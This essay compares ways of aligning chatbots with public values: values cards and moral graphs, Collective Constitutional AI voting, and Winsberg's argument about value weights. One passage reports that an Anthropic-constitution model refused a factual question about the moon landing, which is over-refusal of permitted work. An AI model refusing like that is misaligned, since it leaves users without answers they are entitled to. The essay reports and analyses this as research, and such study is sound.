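Joe still has to resist the cake. A myopic chooser drops the plan as soon as he feels tempted. A sophisticated chooser expects this and drinks a litre of water beforehand to reduce his cravings. A resolute chooser sticks to his plan. DesRoches thinks Joe should be resolute, because he then eats the same healthy lunch without the discomfort of drinking the water.

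DesRoches doesn't claim that this covers every choice. He treats the satisfaction of such preferences as evidence that Joe is better off, not as what well-being consists of.

This could help in some cases where Edelman's theory struggles. Joe would probably be delighted if a pill kept him healthy, so Edelman's tests might count looking after his diet as only a means. An interviewer might then not write a card about it. But Carolyn could easily act on his commitment by putting the fruit at the front.

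Carolyn would still have to find out that Joe has it. If he eats cake for a month, he may be weak-willed, or he may care less about his health than he says, and DesRoches accepts that values-based preferences may not show up in choices. Carolyn would have to ask him, and perhaps also ask what he means by health. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI assistant asking this of a user who wants "healthy living". The user may turn out to want vitality and joy in physical activity more than better test results. If Joe wants the same, eating cake after an evening of dancing might suit him well.

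### Voting on short statements

A developer whose chatbot serves millions of people also needs some way to combine what those people want. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used voting to do this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, and trained what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. Participants used a version of pol.is to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could add their own after casting 30 votes, and they contributed 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that this kind of training couldn't act on, which left 275.

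Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement *s* received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the share of each group that agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Suppose 99% of the larger group and 67% of the smaller one want the chatbot to tell jokes, while 86% of both groups want it to ask questions. Jokes have slightly more support overall, at about 88%. But multiplying the two groups' support gives jokes a score of about 0.66 (0.99 × 0.67) and questions about 0.74 (0.86 × 0.86). The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had written itself. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the statement about questions would be included.

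*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring makes it harder for one large group to outvote another, but it protects only groups that the software identifies. If one person in ten in each of two groups objected to a statement for religious reasons, the statement could still score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and become a principle.

The voters mostly agreed with each other. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. This poses a problem for the Meaning Alignment Institute, because these people found plenty of common ground without an interviewer to help them look beyond their slogans.

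Huang and colleagues then reworded the winning statements as instructions beginning "Choose the response that" and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and the other with Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested. It was also more likely to answer some controversial questions that have a factual answer. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the other model refused.

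### How vague the winners are

Klingefjord and colleagues think voting produces agreement on statements that are often "vague or vapid". Their best example is the fourth principle in the public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". The principles about choosing the response that is "as smart as possible" or "has the least jealousy towards humans" aren't much better.

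But other principles are specific. The model should ask for clarification if it isn't sure what the user means, and it shouldn't fall for tricks such as a user claiming that the model is in training mode. Another principle is that responses should be accessible and flexible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues think this principle may explain the comparatively large drop in bias in the disability category.

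Klingefjord and colleagues also chose one of their examples badly. They say the process produced shared "values" that include a statement that the AI should rectify historical injustices. It was one of the researchers' own 21 opening statements, which they had marked as potentially controversial, so it isn't a good example of what the public came up with.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out, and that the model has to decide between principles when they conflict. They also had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. It also cites a study by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles made models relatively harmless but that specific ones helped steer finer behaviour. A developer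 who wants precise control therefore probably needs more detailed principles.

A chatbot could give the Christian girl different advice under the public constitution than under the moral graph. Several of the public's principles call for balance, including a preference for information reflecting "all sides of a situation". A chatbot following that principle might give her a list of arguments for and against abortion. In the institute's trial, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

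This difference might come from the question rather than the method. People writing rules for a chatbot probably think of politics and news, where balance matters a lot, and people thinking about a frightened girl might not choose balance even in a vote. The institute ran a pol.is group on her question, so it could check which statements won. Klingefjord and colleagues compare how satisfied the groups were, but not what they chose.

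### A boy who won't take his Ritalin

Klingefjord and colleagues use a sample conversation about Ritalin to argue that cards give clearer guidance than principles. In the conversation, a boy hates how the drug makes him feel and is bored at school. His parent is overwhelmed because the teachers get angry when he doesn't take it, and doesn't believe much else is possible.

GPT-4 chose a card for each reply by describing the context at that point and searching the moral graph for a matching context. It then reasoned about which of the card's attentional policies applied. For comparison, the researchers had Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, choose the most relevant principle from its constitution for each reply.

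Claude picked a principle against giving medical advice, and later picked one that favours "life, liberty, and personal security". Its replies were sensible but dull. It told the parent to talk to the doctor and the teachers, consider a second opinion and stay hopeful.

The principle about liberty hardly constrains the reply. A chatbot could follow it by telling the parent either to respect the boy's wish to stop taking the pills or to protect his health by insisting on them.

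"Igniting Curiosity", a card from the trial's parenting question, seems useful when the parent mentions boredom. According to its summary, ChatGPT should spark curiosity in the user and "help them do the same for others". A chatbot following the card could ask what the boy enjoys, when he last seemed absorbed in something, and whether his teachers know about it. Most parents would probably find those questions more helpful than advice to stay hopeful.

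But the chatbot would have to interpret the card quite freely. The attentional policies under the summary refer to signs of curiosity in "the user" and opportunities to guide "the user" towards their passions, and here the user is the parent. If ChatGPT followed the card literally, it would look for the passions of a parent who has just said they are overwhelmed.

The card also doesn't help decide whether the boy should take his pill tomorrow morning. It doesn't cover how much his dislike of the drug should count against his doctor's judgement, or what to do if he suddenly stops taking it. The principle against medical advice is blunt, but it bars the chatbot from settling those questions itself. A developer might well want both the principle and the card for this conversation.

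The comparison isn't a fair test of cards against principles, because the two sets of replies came from different models and no one rated them blind. Claude had also suggested asking the teachers how to keep the boy more engaged, which is close to what the curiosity card would recommend.

The example is also a weak test of public voting. Klingefjord and colleagues caption it as an illustration of Collective Constitutional AI, but in the main text they treat the principles as Anthropic's own. The main text is probably right, because the phrase "life, liberty, and personal security" closely matches wording in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, one of Anthropic's sources.

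### Cards that suit every question equally well

The institute also wanted its cards to generalise, because a card specific enough for one conversation might be useless in another. Its evidence that they do is that participants picked cards from other questions as often as cards from their own, about 38% of the time. Critics can take this as a sign that the cards are too vague.

The way the software selected the cards also makes the result hard to interpret. It first narrowed the field to the 12 newest cards and the 12 that people had picked most often when shown them, then looked for the six most similar to the participant's own card. This favored popular cards, whichever question they came from. People's tendency to pick generally appealing cards could have hidden some of the difference that the test was meant to detect.

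The result also seems to conflict with another of the institute's claims. Klingefjord and colleagues say that each value in the moral graph applies only within a limited area, and that this makes a model less likely to push any one value too far. If people find a card just as suitable for questions about abortion, homework and the Capitol riot, it isn't obvious where that area ends.

They could reply that a context can occur in more than one question. For example, "When advising someone in distress" fits both the pregnant girl and the parent of the boy on Ritalin. But this reply works only for cards that people picked because of a shared context. Separate results for each card would help, since an average of 38% could include some cards that suit all three questions and others that suit only one.

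A simple control would include a question that most cards shouldn't fit, such as how to convert miles to kilometres. If participants still thought "Igniting Curiosity" was wise to apply 38% of the time, they would be approving of curiosity in general. If the figure fell to 5%, the original result would look much more like evidence that the value applies to many different questions.

### From a person's value to a chatbot's instruction

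Even if the cards are specific enough and people endorse them, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should do what the cards describe. By Edelman's own test, a person with a constitutive policy wouldn't want a clone to carry it out for them, and a chatbot is rather like the clone.

For example, the card of the father who likes exploring things with his son could become "ChatGPT should explore things with children". The boy might then spend his evenings happily asking ChatGPT about volcanoes while his father watches television. The chatbot would be following the card but taking away what the father found meaningful. It would serve him better by suggesting a kitchen experiment for him and his son to do together.

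A developer has to decide whether the chatbot should act on a value or help the user act on it. Some of the trial's cards are clear about this. "Religious Adherence", for instance, is about helping users follow their own religion. Edelman and colleagues also favour this kind of help in their 2025 paper, proposing "value-stewardship agents" that would help people clarify and pursue their values.

The number of people an adviser talks to also matters. Klingefjord and colleagues observe that a chatbot can talk with hundreds of millions of people, which no human has ever had to deal with. If a woman who values courage tells a friend to quit a dull job, the friend can allow for the fact that the woman always gives such advice. A chatbot that gave the same encouragement to everybody with a dull job might cause a lot of resignations, including many that people would regret.

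### What a card leaves out of a decision

The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2024) argues in *Managing Values in Science* that nobody can in practice package values and hand them to someone else. He is writing about scientists who want to advise the public without imposing their own values. His argument implies that the public could not give these scientists a list of its values to work with.

He imagines someone who wants to cross the street in front of a large truck and asks an expert whether there is time. To answer yes or no, the expert has to estimate when the truck will arrive and weigh the harm of a collision against the benefit of getting across. Even if the pedestrian has handed over a card that lists safety and punctuality, the expert still doesn't know whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hit is acceptable.

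Winsberg concludes that scientists need values in the decision-theory sense, meaning preferences over possible outcomes with a numerical weight for each. A scientist should demand stronger evidence that a drug isn't toxic than that a belt buckle is sound, because a toxic drug does more harm than a faulty buckle. But a faulty buckle matters much more to someone who will wear the belt up a mountain, and there are far too many such outcomes to list.

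Weights are also hard to separate from beliefs. People often just decide, and may not know how far they were guided by what they wanted and how far by what they thought would happen. Winsberg treats weights as something a theorist has to assume to make sense of a person's choices. On his view they need not exist in anybody's mind, which would leave an interviewer with nothing to uncover.

Edelman would reject that definition, because he thinks values are things people attend to and can learn to describe. Winsberg accepts that values would be fairly easy to pass on if they were only "desirable things", which is roughly what a card lists. So they disagree partly about what the word "values" means. But somebody still has to supply the missing weights when the stakes are high, whatever those weights are called.

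In the Ritalin conversation, for example, whether ChatGPT should tell the parent to call the doctor tonight depends on how likely the boy is to come to harm and how much a needless call would matter. Two parents with identical cards could answer differently. The moral graph wouldn't settle the question either, because its arrows don't record how much of one value people would give up for another. In practice, the language model or the company that trained it would set that trade-off.

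Winsberg's argument is less of a problem for ordinary advice. Asking what the boy enjoys takes almost no effort, so a chatbot can do it without knowing precisely how much curiosity matters. The argument also gives no reason to prefer written rules to cards, since a constitution that requires both the most helpful and the least dangerous response omits the weights too.

The Ritalin example gives some support to preferences, because raters' choices between two replies to the parent reflect how they weigh the risks. But a rater who thinks Ritalin is harmless may choose differently from one who thinks it is dangerous, even if they share the same values. A developer who collects only the choices can't tell whether to correct a false belief or respect a different value. Values cards separate values from beliefs about Ritalin but don't record how people weigh the risks, so a developer might reasonably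 collect both cards and choices.

Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have explored a different remedy, in which scientists directly involve the people affected in decisions about method. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar for chatbots, with participants judging how a model behaves in particular cases. These judgments would show how participants apply their principles when it matters.

### Thick models and a missing test

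Edelman and colleagues (2025) use values cards as an example of a "thick" model of value. They contrast such models with preferences and with "values-as-text", their name for constitutions and other unstructured writing. They imagine a chatbot told to "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help the student pass by answering, help the student learn by refusing, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They argue that the word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do, so the chatbot may interpret it differently each time.

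This is a fair criticism of short constitutions, but it also applies to values cards, because they are text too. A language model still has to interpret a phrase like "opportunities to guide the user towards their passions", and it might do so differently on different days. The interview filters out rules and slogans, and the graph records which value applies where. That may well reduce the problem, but nobody can prove in advance how a model will interpret a card.

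The paper also gives rules a larger place in the approach. The 2024 interview mainly looked for the values beneath a rule, but Edelman and colleagues now want to represent norms, such as keeping promises and respecting boundaries, alongside values. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. To avoid this, the moderator needs to understand what the rule against slurs is for and what the community itself accepts. People who think written rules serve better could reasonably count this as a concession.

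Their plans for the economy would worsen the weakness Edelman admitted in 2021. They suggest an AI intermediary could negotiate for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much their customers flourish, as measured by the customers' own values. A gym would then earn more when its members had lasting vitality, not just when they paid their fees. But it would have a reason to coach its members on what to tell the intermediary. A membership fee is a poor measure of vitality, but it is much easier to check. The paper lists resistance to this kind of manipulation as an open question.

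A developer would first have to train a model on cards and find out how it behaves. Klingefjord and colleagues outline two ways to train it. Human raters or a language model could score replies by how well they follow the winning card for each context. Or the developer could generate a reply for each card and train the model to prefer replies that follow wiser cards. Both methods would turn the cards back into scores or preferences between replies, though with a record of where those came from.

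In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as "mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They also considered it an open question whether values collected as attentional policies can reliably guide an AI agent in ways users would endorse.

An experiment like Huang and colleagues' would be a good way to answer this question. The institute could interview a few hundred people and also have them vote on short statements about the same questions. It would then train two copies of one model in the same way, one on the moral graph and the other on the winning statements. People who hadn't taken part would compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. A third copy, trained on the participants' own choices between pairs of replies, would show whether either of the others was worth the extra work.
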